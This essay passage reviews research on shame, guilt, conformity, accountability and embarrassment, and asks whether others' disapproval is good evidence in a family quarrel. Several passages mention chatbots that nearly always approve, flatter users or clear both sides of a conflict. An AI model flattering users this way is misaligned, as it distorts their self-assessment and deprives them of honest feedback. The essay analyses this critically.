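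Smith and Mill would probably disagree about the friend's wince. Smith would say it shows the woman how her conduct looks from outside. Mill would say the useful part is the reason the friend can give, and that the threat of losing the friend's goodwill mostly gets in the way. Knowing what a loss of standing measures would help decide between these views.

### What shame and self-esteem measure

A person's reputation depends on what other people value and what they believe about her. A cold tone or a missing invitation shows how far their opinion of her has fallen, but it is evidence that she did wrong only to the extent that their values are sound and their beliefs are true.

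Shame seems to forecast this fall. *Shame closely tracks the threat of devaluation by others, even across cultures* (Sznycer, Tooby and colleagues, 2016) tested the theory that shame evolved to protect people against devaluation, in which others come to care less about their welfare. The researchers wrote 29 scenarios, such as looking after one's children badly, being ungenerous, or having poor table manners. Some participants rated how negatively they would view a person of their own age and sex in each scenario, and others rated how much shame they would feel in it themselves. The researchers averaged each group's ratings for each scenario and calculated the correlation between the two sets of averages, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match.

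| Country | Participants | Correlation between shame and devaluation |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 118 adults, online | 0.69 |
| India | 155 adults, online | 0.79 |
| Israel | 165 people at a university (24 of the scenarios) | 0.67 |

Different people supplied the two ratings, so nobody could have matched them to seem consistent. In a second study with new participants, the correlations for shame were 0.79 in the United States and 0.82 in India, but only 0.23 and 0.36 for sadness, so general unhappiness doesn't explain the result. A follow-up, *Cross-cultural invariances in the architecture of shame* (2018), reports an average correlation of 0.84 across 15 small-scale communities with 899 participants. *The Shame System Operates With High Precision* presents further data from the United States and India, in which the match held even among acts people considered about equally disgraceful.

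People evidently know their community's standards well. But averaging over many participants cancels out individual differences, so the woman could still badly misjudge how her brother will react.

These standards may have nothing to do with truth, or even with conduct. One scenario was not knowing how to load or fire a gun. When Sznycer and colleagues chose scenarios on which Americans and Indians disagreed, shame in one country no longer matched devaluation in the other. If such an act is equally wrong in both places, people in at least one of them feel the wrong amount of shame about it. *The evolution of shame and its display* explains that, on the same theory, anticipated shame also depends on how likely the audience is to find out. That likelihood matters a great deal to a person's reputation but has no bearing on whether she did wrong.

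People can feel shame over something they know they didn't do. In *The true trigger of shame*, Robertson, Sznycer and colleagues (2018) asked US adults to imagine being a waiter who puts a $50 bill into the shared tip box and takes out $50 in change. Participants expected to feel more ashamed if coworkers walked in just as the waiter was taking out the change, and most ashamed if the coworkers stared at them.

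In the laboratory, the same team had 57 women play a game in which they could keep their tokens or give them to the group. The experimenters then told about half of them, chosen at random, that nobody wanted to keep working with them, and showed them comments blaming their low contributions. These players felt more ashamed than the others, but how much a player had given made no detectable difference to her shame. A study this small could have missed a modest effect of real contributions. Still, among the 25 women who had given everything, those who were rejected also felt more ashamed, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

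Accusations can change what the accused believes as well as how he feels. Robertson and colleagues recount the case of Joseph Dick, an American sailor who confessed to a rape and murder after aggressive police questioning, served 12 years in prison, and publicly apologized to the victim's family. He had been on duty aboard his ship at the time of the crime, and the DNA matched another man, who testified that he had acted alone. Smith thought false accusations hurt so much because an innocent man knows what he has done, but hardly anyone knows perfectly what he is capable of doing. Other people's distrust therefore feeds a doubt that he can't settle by himself.

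The psychologist Mark Leary similarly argues, in his sociometer theory, that self-esteem gauges how much other people value and accept someone, and that a drop in it signals that they may reject her. In a 1995 experiment by Leary and colleagues, people thought less of themselves when they believed a group had chosen to leave them out, but not when they believed the choice was random. Self-esteem could track acceptance accurately without showing whether the group had good reasons for its choice.

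For some questions, though, the woman mostly needs to know whether other people accept what she did. Her brother knows best whether she hurt him, and his coldness is good evidence that he will rely on her less. Disapproval also helps show whether a joke offended someone or an email sounded rude. It is much weaker evidence about whether her brother is manipulative or her exhaustion justified canceling.

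### Learning from a group and giving in to it

In 1955, the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two ways in which a group can influence someone. Under informational influence, she takes other people's judgments as evidence because she wants to be accurate. Under normative influence, she goes along with the group because she wants its approval. Either kind could lead the woman to apologize to her brother.

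Solomon Asch's experiments of the early 1950s are the most famous demonstration of group pressure. Participants said which of three lines matched another in length, after several actors had all given the same obviously wrong answer. *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* (Willer, Kuwabara and Macy, 2009) reports that 32% of participants' answers on these trials were wrong, and that 74% of participants erred at least once. People who judged the lines alone made almost no mistakes.

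In the same experiment, about two-thirds of the answers were right despite unanimous opposition, and a quarter of the participants never gave in. In Asch's later variations, a single ally who answered correctly eliminated most of the errors, and people made far fewer errors when they wrote their answers privately. Much of the influence was therefore probably normative, meaning that people went along to fit in.

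Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader repeated the experiment in Switzerland and published the results in 2023. Their participants gave wrong answers 33% of the time, almost the same rate as in the 1950s. When the researchers paid for correct answers, the error rate fell to 25%, so payment weakened the group's influence but didn't remove it.

People are more likely to treat others' opinions as evidence when a question has no obvious answer. *Social Influences on Policy Preferences* (Sunstein, 2016) found that learning the majority's opinion of a policy significantly shifted people's support for it, unless their views were already firm. Shifting toward the majority can be reasonable if the majority knows something, but everyone who does so makes the majority look larger without adding any evidence.

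Smith noticed that the less certain people are, the more they care about others' opinions. He wrote that poets suffer terribly from bad reviews, while the mathematicians he knew hardly minded neglect because they could prove they were right. People in a quarrel, like poets, usually can't prove they are right, which leaves them open to both good advice and group pressure.

### When having to explain oneself improves thinking

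Disapproval can affect judgment before anyone expresses it, because people may think harder about a decision they expect to have to justify. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research on accountability in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and concluded that only some kinds help. People think most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, wants accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares more about how the decision was made than how it turned out.

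When people know what their audience thinks, the easiest way to win its approval is to adopt its view without examining the evidence. If they don't know, they have to prepare for a range of objections, and may discover their own mistake in the process. This is less likely once they have committed to a view, because they may think just as hard, but about reasons why they were right.

Suppose the woman is still deciding whether to cancel. If she expects to explain herself to a cousin whose reaction she can't guess, she may ask whether her brother has any other help and find out about the van. If the cousin always says that family comes first, she will probably turn up without considering whether she is too tired to carry furniture safely. Once she has canceled, a demand for an explanation is more likely to produce excuses. She can also predict the reaction of a chatbot that nearly always approves,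 but she doesn't have to change her position to suit it, because it will adopt hers.

More thought doesn't always improve judgment. Lerner and Tetlock also describe accountable people giving weight to irrelevant details, apparently because they are trying to take everything into account. And people usually know their friends' and relatives' views, so much everyday accountability is probably the kind that produces conformity.

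### Disapproval that nobody means

The economist Timur Kuran calls it preference falsification when people misrepresent what they want or believe because of social pressure. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he argues that this damages public knowledge, since people who hide an unpopular opinion also hide the facts and reasons behind it. Willer and colleagues cite a small-scale example in which most college students were privately less comfortable with heavy drinking than they believed other students were.

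A norm like this can outlast its support. In *Living a Lie*, Duffy and Lafky (2018) ran an experiment in which people's private preferences gradually changed. The old behavior could persist even after most participants had come to share what was once a minority opinion, because they didn't know they were now the majority.

Disapproval of an opinion can also weaken for reasons unrelated to its merits. Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2017) found in *From Extreme to Mainstream* that Donald Trump's rise in popularity made people more willing to express xenophobic views in public. People also judged someone less negatively for expressing such a view where it was popular. Disapproval therefore depended partly on the view's popularity, which is weak evidence of its truth.

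Suppose the woman's friend engages in preference falsification by keeping half of his objections to himself, though he judges her as accurately as before. If he does object, her confidence that she was right should still fall from 50% to 22%, because withholding objections at random doesn't make the remaining ones less reliable. But his approval should now raise her confidence only to 58%, instead of 73%. A tactful friend's approval can therefore be weak evidence, like a flattering chatbot's.

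Willer and colleagues studied the opposite problem, which they call false enforcement, where people express disapproval they don't feel. In their first experiment, 52 students tasted three nonalcoholic wines, two of them identical and the third containing vinegar. Before rating the wines, each student saw ratings supposedly from four other tasters, who were in fact simulated by computer. All four praised one of the identical wines and rated the other far lower, on average below the one with vinegar. Just over half of the students preferred the wine the group had praised. A fifth simulated taster then dissented, rating the identical wines equally.

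The students then graded each other's tasting ability. When the grades were anonymous, those who had sided with the group graded the dissenter higher than the tasters they had agreed with, but they graded him lower when the grades were public.

In the second experiment, 76 students evaluated an academic text that the physicist Alan Sokal had written to be unintelligible and the researchers attributed to a Harvard professor. Students who rated it privately gave it an average of 1.56, where an A counts as 4. Those who rated it publicly, after seeing four admiring reviews, gave it an average of 2.73. The students who had praised the text then rated its lone critic below his peers, but only when their grades were public.

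The researchers argue that people who conform for approval worry that others will notice, and that criticizing a dissenter makes them look sincere. Centola, Macy and Willer (2005) had shown with a computer model that when people behave this way, a very small number of true believers can set off a cascade in which much of a population enforces a norm it privately rejects.

The experiments were small, and the evidence that the enforcers were insincere is only indirect, because the researchers chose not to ask about private beliefs. About 22% of the wine tasters preferred the wine that the group had condemned, although the wines were identical. Some people evidently taste a difference anyway, so some who sided with the group may have been sincere. In the second experiment, the private raters did not see the admiring reviews, so part of the gap could be honest persuasion. The difference between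 public and private grades is harder to explain away. False enforcement may also happen only when people are already unsure. In a pilot study, the students refused to go along when the simulated tasters praised the wine with vinegar in it.

Tact makes the friend's approval less informative, and insincere criticism would do the same to his objections. Suppose that in a fifth of all quarrels he scolds the woman to look loyal to her brother, regardless of the merits, and otherwise judges as before. His objections should then lower her confidence only to 32%, while his approval is as informative as before. She should therefore give less weight to approval from people who avoid conflict and to criticism from people who are trying to impress someone.

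It is uncertain how often such posturing succeeds. In the wine and text experiments, the researchers asked everyone to grade everyone else, but critics usually have to speak up uninvited, as Kim and Zuckerman Sivan (2017) point out in *Faking It Is Hard to Do*. In their online experiments, participants read about college students discussing alcohol. They considered a critic sincere when someone had asked for his opinion, but grew suspicious if he spoke up unprompted in a situation where people had reason to pretend. Kim and Zuckerman Sivan infer that many people may withhold criticism to avoid looking suspicious, which is another reason not to read silence as approval. The woman can partly solve this problem by asking her friend directly.

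### Whose disapproval is evidence

How strongly someone disapproves is a poor guide to whether he is right. A better guide is whether he would have reacted differently if the woman had behaved well. To react differently, he has to know what happened, including what she left out or never knew.

He should also form his opinion before he hears what the others think or which answer she hopes for. The wine tasters gave the dissenter more credit when nobody could see their grades, so she will probably get more honest answers if she asks each friend separately rather than in a group chat. Even then, her relatives may share a mistaken idea of what siblings owe each other, so it would be stronger evidence if her brother's oldest friend and her own oldest friend both thought she was wrong.

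Finally, critics are more careful when they lose something by being wrong, as the Swiss participants were when correct answers earned money. In quarrels, critics usually risk more by objecting than by being wrong. The friend risks the woman's goodwill by objecting, whether or not he is right, and loses little by wrongly reassuring her. Someone who will host both siblings for the holidays has more to lose if he wrongly criticizes or wrongly reassures her, although he may also want to keep the peace regardless of who is right.

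Few critics meet all of these conditions. Many tests of chatbots use the verdicts of Reddit readers as the standard. These readers hear one side of the story, can read each other's comments, and lose almost nothing by being wrong. When a chatbot clears someone they blamed, it may occasionally be right. This objection is weaker against the ELEPHANT test, in which models often cleared both parties to the same conflict.

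## Do shame and guilt lead people to admit errors?

A friend who judges a quarrel correctly can improve the woman's judgment only if she accepts his verdict. When he tells her that she let her brother down, she may feel guilt, a painful judgment about something she did ("I broke a promise"), or shame, a painful judgment about herself ("I'm unreliable"). Many psychologists believe that guilt leads people to own up and make amends, while shame leads them to hide or blame someone else, but the evidence is less one-sided, particularly when people can see a way to put things right. Nearly all of this evidence concerns what people do after a failure rather than whether they judge the failure accurately.

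### Judging the act and judging oneself

Charles Darwin observed that people who feel shame over a moral lapse tend to "avert, bend down, or hide their faces", but according to *A Comparison of the Social-Adaptive Perspective and Functionalist Perspective*, he didn't clearly distinguish shame from guilt. The psychoanalyst Helen Block Lewis did in *Shame and Guilt in Neurosis* (1971), arguing that shame is about the self and guilt is about what the person did.

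The psychologist June Tangney built a research program on this distinction. She reasons that people can change their behavior more easily than who they are. If the woman thinks she did a bad thing, she can apologize, or keep her promise next time. If she thinks she is a bad person, she sees nothing she can fix, so she may try to escape the pain by avoiding her brother or deciding that the quarrel was his fault. Blaming him is an example of what psychologists call externalization of blame, which means holding other people or circumstances responsible for one's own fault.

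Researchers in this tradition usually measure how prone people are to each emotion with a questionnaire called the Test of Self-Conscious Affect (TOSCA). It describes everyday lapses, such as forgetting a lunch date with a friend, and asks people how likely they would be to react in various ways. Wanting to make it up to the friend counts toward guilt, thinking "I'm inconsiderate" counts toward shame, and complaining that the boss distracted them counts toward externalization of blame.

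This test has a serious problem because it partly assumes what researchers use it to show. If wanting to make amends counts as guilt, then guilt-prone people will want to make amends by definition. *Intersubjectivity and interaction as crucial for understanding the moral role of shame* (Montes Sánchez, 2014) makes this objection and also argues that Tangney's findings, which describe people who feel shame easily and often, may not apply to a single episode of shame in anyone else. For example, if shame-prone people have low self-esteem, it doesn't follow that feeling ashamed of one canceled promise lowers a person's self-esteem.

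Results do change with the measure. According to the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, a researcher named Tignor noticed that guilt tended to look good in studies that used scenarios and bad in studies that used checklists of how people generally feel. *Shame, guilt, and personality judgment* found that shame-prone people described their own personalities as less well adjusted, but their peers' descriptions didn't confirm this. *Introducing the GASP Scale* presents a questionnaire that scores two parts of shame separately. People who tended to judge themselves harshly after a public lapse made fewer unethical decisions, while a tendency to withdraw had no such benefit. The two tendencies were only weakly correlated, so a test that adds them together could easily hide the benefit of the first.

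### Shame, blame and reoffending

Arrest records avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on how a questionnaire defines guilt. For *Two Faces of Shame*, Tangney, Stuewig and Martinez (2014) recruited 476 inmates at a county jail outside Washington, DC. They measured each inmate's proneness to guilt, shame and blaming others soon after the inmate arrived. They interviewed 332 of the inmates a year after release and obtained official arrest records for 446.

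Guilt-prone inmates were less likely to reoffend in that first year. Shame-proneness by itself didn't predict reoffending, but it was linked to reoffending in two opposite ways. Shame-prone inmates were much more likely to blame others, and inmates who blamed others reoffended more. But among inmates who blamed others to the same degree, the more shame-prone ones reoffended less.

An example with invented numbers shows how both patterns can hold at once. Suppose there are 90 shame-prone inmates and 90 others.

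| | Those who blame others | Those who don't | All 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shame-prone inmates | 30 of 60 reoffend (50%) | 6 of 30 reoffend (20%) | 40% |
| Other inmates | 18 of 30 reoffend (60%) | 18 of 60 reoffend (30%) | 40% |

The shame-prone inmates do ten points better in each of the first two columns. But twice as many of them blame others, which cancels out their advantage, so the last column alone would suggest that shame makes no difference.

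The study is only weak evidence that shame helps people face their faults as long as they don't blame someone else. The researchers measured shame and blame at the same time, so they can't show that one led to the other. People who tend to blame others may also differ in many other ways that affect whether they end up back in jail.

The protective side of shame may also have little to do with self-examination. The questions about wanting to hide accounted for most of both patterns, while harsh judgments of oneself did not. Pacific Standard's *Can Shame Predict Whether a Released Felon Will Reoffend?* quotes the researchers as suggesting that shame-prone people may withdraw from everyone after release, including friends who would get them into trouble, and that they may use the time alone to rethink. Withdrawal alone could keep them out of jail without their admitting anything, even to themselves.

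*Reconsidering the Differences Between Shame and Guilt* also questions the usual explanation of blame. It suggests that an ashamed person's anger is a more immediate reaction to whoever hurt her self-esteem, one that doesn't require her to reason about who was responsible. If so, the woman might snap at her friend simply because his verdict hurt. The paper also points out that guilt leads to amends only if people accept responsibility, and that people defend themselves against guilt too, by denying that they meant any harm or by playing down the harm. If the woman tells herself that her brother could easily have found someone else to help, she can avoid guilt without blaming him for anything.

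### When people can repair the damage

Colin Leach and Atilla Cidam proposed that shame has such different effects because some failures are easier to repair than others. In *When is shame linked to constructive approach orientation?* (2015), they combined the results of 90 published samples, with a total of 12,364 participants, to examine how shame related to "constructive approach", which includes helping others and trying to improve oneself. They also compared shame with guilt across 42 samples.

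The measure *g* expresses the strength of a relationship as a difference between two groups in standard deviations, a unit of how much people typically vary. If *g* were 0.47, the average ashamed person would be more constructive than about 68% of people who weren't ashamed, compared with about 37% if *g* were -0.34. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| What people could repair | Shame, 90 samples | Shame, 42 samples | Guilt, 42 samples |
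|---|---|---|---|
| The failure was more reparable | 0.47 [0.37, 0.55] | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Their social image was more reparable | 0.37 [0.06, 0.68] | – | – |
| The failure was less reparable | -0.34 [-0.53, -0.14] | -0.08 | 0.27 |

When people could repair the failure, shame was as constructive as guilt. When repair was harder, guilt still had a positive relationship with constructive responses, while shame had a negative one in the main analysis and almost none in the smaller one. The harm from shame is therefore less certain than it appears from the -0.34 alone. The estimate for social image is also imprecise, and the true figure could be close to zero.

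In an interview for The Daily Campus' *UConn professor researches how shame turns into action* (2015), Leach contrasted a student who does badly on a test, and can study harder for the next one, with someone whose friendship has ended for good. A failure is also hard to repair when the people it hurt are out of reach, or when the person at fault sees little chance of improving. Patheos' *How failure distinguishes “good” and “bad” shame* quotes Leach and Cidam arguing that researchers who consider shame destructive have concentrated on the last case, where people see the flaw as a permanent part of themselves. Even then, a person may be able to restore her reputation with those who know what she did. The woman can still show her brother that he can rely on her, even though she can't go back and carry his furniture.

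This explains why both camps could point to real evidence. However, most of the evidence for this explanation comes from comparing studies that differ in many ways besides reparability. Published studies also tend to overrepresent striking results. A more direct test would vary how reparable a failure seems and check whether the effects of shame change.

Cibich, Woodyatt and Wenzel (2016), in *Moving beyond "shame is bad"*, agree that shame becomes a problem mainly when it seems irreparable and people respond by avoiding it. But when Cibich (2019), in *When does shame become problematic for well-being?*, examined what makes shame seem reparable, the results were mixed. People's beliefs about whether a person can change didn't alter the effects of shame. The effects of stigma, and of belonging to groups with conflicting standards, were inconsistent. She also found that people can feel the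 urge to avoid and the urge to repair at the same time. The woman might dread the call to her brother and still want to apologize, so her friend shouldn't take a week without a call to mean that she feels no remorse.

### Learning who got hurt

An experiment in 20 countries suggests that people behave better when they know whom their choices hurt, and that being watched by strangers makes little difference. Molho (2025) summarizes the experiment, which she ran with colleagues, in *Wilfully ignoring inconvenient information decreases prosociality across diverse cultures*. The 7,978 participants chose between a selfish and a more generous way of dividing real money with a stranger. Some knew exactly what each choice would cost the stranger. Others could find out for free or choose not to. A third group had full information and was told that all participants would be able to see their choices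 online.

When people had full information, 60% chose the generous option, compared with 41% when they could avoid that information (University of Amsterdam, 2025). Making the choices public had almost no effect, even on shame-prone people. The pattern was similar across countries, so it doesn't seem to be specific to the Western samples that dominate this research.

The researchers attribute the difference to guilt, but they didn't measure how guilty people felt while choosing. Some participants may just not have bothered to look. The best evidence for guilt is that information had a larger effect on people who scored as more prone to guilt than to shame on a questionnaire. Molho also cautions that the audience was made up of anonymous strangers, and that people might care much more about an audience that could act on their reputation later. In *What's Behind Image?*, Regner (2021) found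 that shame-prone people did give more when their choice was public and others could identify them. The woman's brother and her friend can identify her too.

Regner also found that guilt-prone people gave more than others except when the experiment offered an excuse for selfishness. A chatbot that tells her that canceling was a healthy boundary might work as such an excuse. Its approval might also make her less inclined to ask her brother how the move went, which is the only way she would hear about the van. Neither experiment involved a chatbot, though, and dividing money with a stranger is very different from a family quarrel.

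*Human neurocomputational mechanisms of guilt-driven and shame-driven altruistic behavior* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured guilt and shame and gave people a chance to make amends. Each of 42 participants joined three other players in estimating numbers of dots. Whenever someone made a mistake, another person supposedly received a painful electric shock. The other players were working with the researchers, and the victim didn't exist. The researchers varied how strong the shock was and how many of the other players had also made a mistake. After each round, the participant decided how much money to give the victim.

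Guilt rose more than shame when the shocks were stronger, but shame rose more when fewer people shared responsibility. People who felt more of either emotion paid more, but the effect of guilt (0.22) was about twice that of shame (0.10). Average ratings of the two emotions were about the same, so the difference wasn't due to people feeling guilt more intensely.

The formula that best described the payments was:

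payment = κ × (H / W) + η

The model predicts what a person pays from her share of the harm (the level of harm divided by the number of people who made a mistake), how strongly she responds to that share, and what she would pay regardless. If two people were at fault for a level-4 shock, each tended to pay about as much as someone solely at fault for a level-2 shock. People could feel they owed less without denying the harm, as long as someone else was also to blame. If this carries over to quarrels, a chatbot that describes the brother as partly at fault might reduce the woman's wish to make amends, even if it never defends what she did. The parallel is loose because the victim in the game was never one of the people at fault.

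### Children and the broken toy

Only a few studies directly examine whether people confess. In one well-known task, an experimenter lets a toddler play with a favorite toy whose arm is rigged to fall off. Some children try to repair the toy and tell the experimenter what happened. Others turn away, avoid her, and rarely admit what happened. Nikolić and Hepach (2026) review these studies in *The expression of self-conscious emotions and their motivational and communicative function* and call the first reaction guilt-like and the second shame-like.

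The children can't describe what they feel, so researchers infer guilt from whether they repair and confess. These studies therefore can't show that guilt causes confession, for much the same reason that the TOSCA can't easily show that guilt leads to amends. But they can show how the children behave later. In an unrelated task, those with guilt-like reactions helped the experimenter more often and more quickly, while those with shame-like reactions helped less. Nikolić and Hepach caution that the second group may have been upset about the toy rather than ashamed.

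Experiments with control groups give better evidence that responsibility matters. When another person's block tower fell, three-year-olds did more to repair it if they believed they had knocked it over than if they had seen an adult do it. In another experiment, researchers measured children's pupils, which widen with emotional arousal. After accidentally causing harm, three-year-olds calmed down if they repaired it but stayed aroused if someone else did, so they evidently wanted to fix it themselves. Most of these children lived in Western countries, but five- and six-year-olds in a Chinese study also apologized and helped repair harm that members of their own group had caused.

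### The philosophical case for shame

Several philosophers deny that people would be better off without shame, even if guilt leads to more amends and fewer arrests. In *Shame and Necessity* (1993), Bernard Williams argued that guilt directs someone's attention to what she did and whom she harmed, but doesn't by itself help her understand what kind of person would do it, or how to become someone who wouldn't. Shame can help with this because it involves a view of who she is and how she relates to others. Williams also denied that shame is merely fear of the crowd, since the observer an ashamed person imagines is someone whose reactions she would respect. This observer resembles Adam Smith's impartial spectator.

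Julien Deonna, Raffaele Rodogno and Fabrice Teroni go further in *In Defense of Shame* (2011) and deny that shame needs an audience. On their account, people feel shame when they see themselves as failing to live up, even minimally, to a value they care about. A person could feel it alone, over a standard that nobody around her shares. Someone who never felt it would either have no such values or never notice that she was failing them.

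Montes Sánchez, by contrast, argues that people who feel shame recognize that part of who they are depends on how others see them, and that this recognition makes self-examination possible. She also asks whether guilt is always the better response. Citizens whose governments failed to prevent the genocides in Rwanda and Bosnia may have done nothing to feel guilty about, but shame might still be appropriate.

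Suppose the woman has canceled on her brother, then a colleague, then her friend. Each time, she feels guilty about that cancellation and apologizes sincerely, but she misses the pattern, which shame might have made her notice. A defender of guilt could reply that "I keep canceling on people" is also a judgment about behavior. That seems right, and it suggests the two sides are closer than they appear. Both want her to notice the pattern, and both would think she was wrong to conclude that she can't change.

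Shame needs more evidence than guilt to be accurate. Suppose that unreliable people break 30% of their promises and reliable people break 10%, and that a woman starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that she is unreliable. One broken promise should raise this to only 25%, and three in a row should raise it to 75% if each had a separate cause. After the first, she can be certain that she broke a promise but has little reason to think badly of her character. A friend who calls her selfish after a single lapse is probably overstating, even if he is right about the lapse.

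### From making amends to judging accurately

The combined evidence gives some support to the idea that, if the woman was in the wrong, her friend is more likely to get her to make amends by telling her what she did, whom it hurt and how she could still put it right than by attacking her character. If her brother refuses to speak to her, he makes the failure harder to repair.

The closest evidence on admitting fault comes from *The Psychological Impact of Participation in Victim-Offender Mediation on Offenders*, which compares offenders who went through the courts with offenders who took part in mediation with their victims. The two groups began with similar scores on nearly every measure. Afterward, the mediation group scored higher on taking responsibility, empathy with the victim, guilt, and shame. It seems people can feel more ashamed and accept more responsibility at the same time. But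 mediation is usually voluntary, so those who chose it may have been more ready to change from the start.

These studies don't show that guilt or shame makes people's beliefs more accurate. The inmates were in jail, the players had learned from the experimenters that their estimates were wrong, and the toddlers had every reason to think they had broken the toy. The studies therefore tested how people respond to a fault that was hardly in question, whereas in a quarrel the woman first has to work out whether she was at fault.

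An emotion could make people admit fault more often without making them any better at recognizing it. Suppose that 100 people are in the wrong and 100 are in the right. Without criticism, 40 of the first group and 10 of the second believe they were at fault, so 130 of the 200 judge themselves correctly. Criticism then makes everyone feel guiltier, and the numbers rise to 70 and 40. Thirty more people recognize a real fault and thirty more wrongly blame themselves, so the number who judge correctly is still 130. In a study that counted only apologies from the people in the wrong, this would look like a large improvement. Misplaced self-blame is a real danger, since the women who had given everything in Robertson and colleagues' game still tended to feel more ashamed when the group rejected them.

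People may become more accurate when others criticize their actions rather than their character, because someone who doesn't feel attacked may be more willing to look at the evidence. *Shame on You!*, a study of Chinese employees, is consistent with this idea, since it links shame over failed projects to less learning from them. For personal quarrels, though, the idea is still a conjecture. To test it, researchers would need to criticize both people who were right and people who were wrong, then compare what the two groups privately believed afterward.

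## Do embarrassment and an audience make self-assessment more accurate?

Embarrassment is discomfort at a lapse that others have seen or might see. It could improve people's judgment of themselves by making them take criticism seriously, but it could also make them take it too seriously and think worse of themselves than they deserve. A research group at the University of Lübeck in Germany has studied this with a task that tracks how people form an opinion of their own ability as they receive each score. On average, being watched made no detectable difference to that opinion. People who felt more embarrassed gave more weight to bad news, but this doesn't mean they judged themselves more accurately.

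### How people learn what they are good at

In the Learning of Own Performance task, people estimate things like the height of a house or the weight of an animal. Few people have a firm opinion of how good they are at this, so the researchers can watch one develop. Before each question, participants predict their score, and they earn up to 6 cents if the prediction is accurate. They then have ten seconds to answer, and the computer shows how they rank against 350 other students, for instance that they did better than 72% of the group.

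The scores are fake. Each participant's scores average about 65 on one kind of question and about 35 on the other, regardless of their answers. Participants never see the correct answers, so they can't check their scores.

A simple rule describes how people revise their predictions:

new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × prediction error

The prediction error is a person's score minus the score she expected. The learning rate is the fraction of that error she adds to her expectation. If she expects 50, scores 40 and has a learning rate of 0.35, the prediction error is -10 and her expectation falls by 3.5 points, to 46.5. At a rate of 0 she would ignore her scores, and at a rate of 1 she would always expect to repeat her latest score.

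Müller-Pinzler, Czekalla and colleagues (2019), in *Negativity-bias in forming beliefs about own abilities*, found that the rule fits best with separate learning rates for good news (a score above expectation) and bad news (a score below it). In two of their three experiments, participants took turns with a partner and predicted both their own scores and the partner's. They learned more about themselves from bad news than from good, with average rates of 0.14 for bad news and 0.12 for good in one experiment, and 0.15 and 0.09 in the other. They showed no such bias about their partners, so they weren't just more sensitive to low scores.

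The researchers speculate that people concentrate on their bad scores because they hope to do better on the next question. But the participants couldn't improve, since their answers had no effect on their scores.

### Being watched

In the remaining experiment, 61 people did the task either alone or with an experimenter sitting behind them, supposedly to record aspects of their performance that the computer couldn't. The audience had no overall effect on what people expected of themselves (p = .767, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about three times in four). It didn't significantly change their learning rates either. Telling participants that their partner could see their predictions also had no overall effect.

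Among participants with an audience, the more socially anxious ones leaned more toward bad news (a correlation of -0.39 between anxiety and a score for favoring good news). Without an audience, the correlation was close to zero. All participants were healthy volunteers, so the effect could be different in people with an anxiety disorder.

With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest overall effect. The audience also put little pressure on participants. Only 38% of those whose predictions were visible to a partner said being observed bothered them, and nobody had to justify an answer, so the experiment didn't test accountability in Lerner and Tetlock's sense. A friend who knows the woman well and asks why she canceled might have a larger effect than a silent stranger.

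### Embarrassment and pride

Müller-Pinzler, Czekalla and colleagues (2022), in *Neurocomputational mechanisms of affected beliefs*, gave the task to 69 people and regularly asked how embarrassed and how proud they felt. The average learning rate was 0.25 for good news about oneself and 0.35 for bad news. People who felt more embarrassed learned less from good news relative to bad (rank correlation ρ = -.24), and people who felt more pride learned more from good news relative to bad (ρ = .55). Individuals varied widely, and just under a third learned more from good news than from bad.

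The researchers also measured pupil size, which doesn't depend on what people say they feel. Pupils widened more when scores were worse than expected, especially in people who reported more embarrassment. This suggests that these scores aroused people or held their attention.

These are correlations, so they can't show that embarrassment caused the bias. People who take bad scores to heart form a lower opinion of their ability, which could embarrass them. The researchers think embarrassment and the bias probably influence each other.

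An experiment on social stress makes the answer less clear. In *Self-beneficial belief updating as a coping mechanism for stress-induced negative affect*, Czekalla, Stierand and colleagues (2021) had 29 people give a five-minute speech to a committee that was supposedly judging their verbal skills and body language. Thirty others held a hand in ice water, and another 30 read a text aloud with nobody present. Everyone then did the estimation task.

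The people who had given the speech no longer favored bad news, while the other two groups still did. Across all three groups, people whose negative feelings (embarrassment, anger, frustration and stress) had risen most tended to favor good news more. In the speech group, those who favored good news recovered better from those feelings. The researchers interpret favoring good news as a way of coping with a threat to one's image.

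Embarrassment can therefore accompany either bias. Which bias occurs may depend on whether the feedback itself is embarrassing or follows embarrassment about something else. If so, the woman might be especially receptive to a chatbot's approval just after her brother has shouted at her, though nobody has tested this.

### What happens when bad news stops arriving

Suppose the woman wants to know how reliable she is on a scale from 0 to 100, and other people's reactions alternate between 40 and 60. A fair estimate is 50. With the average learning rates from the 2022 study, a reaction of 40 takes her from about 50 down to 46, and the next 60 brings her back to about 50. She keeps moving between these values, so her average estimate is 48, two points too low. (The researchers' full model also adjusts for extreme scores, which this example ignores.)

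If a chatbot shows her only the 60s, she moves a quarter of the remaining distance to 60 each time. After nine, she is within a point of 60, and she ends up rating herself ten points too high. Filtering out the 40s creates an error about five times as large as the one it removes. This ratio doesn't depend on the choice of 40 and 60, since reactions of 20 and 80 would triple both errors.

But a weaker filter could help her. The next table shows where her estimate settles on average when the reactions come in random order and only some of the 40s reach her.

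| Share of the 40s that reach her | Her average estimate |
|---|---|
| All | 48 |
| Five in seven | 50 |
| Half | 52 |
| One in four | 55 |
| None | 60 |

Hiding two in seven of the bad reactions would exactly cancel her bias, but hiding half would leave her estimate about as far off as hiding none. As a rough comparison, even the most critical model that Cheng and colleagues tested objected little more than a third as often as people did. If the same share of the bad reactions reached her, her estimate would settle at about 53.

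The same filter would help someone with a much stronger bias. A person with a rate of 0.1 for good news and 0.4 for bad would settle at 44 if she heard everything and at 48 with the filter. But praise would change her mind slowly because her rate for good news is so low.

Some people with depression may be in this position. Czekalla, Schröder and colleagues (2026), in *Aberrant insula activity to negative and reduced learning from positive feedback*, compared 35 patients with 32 healthy people and found that both groups favored bad news about themselves to a similar degree. Patients with more severe symptoms learned less from good news (a correlation of -0.51) but not more from bad news.

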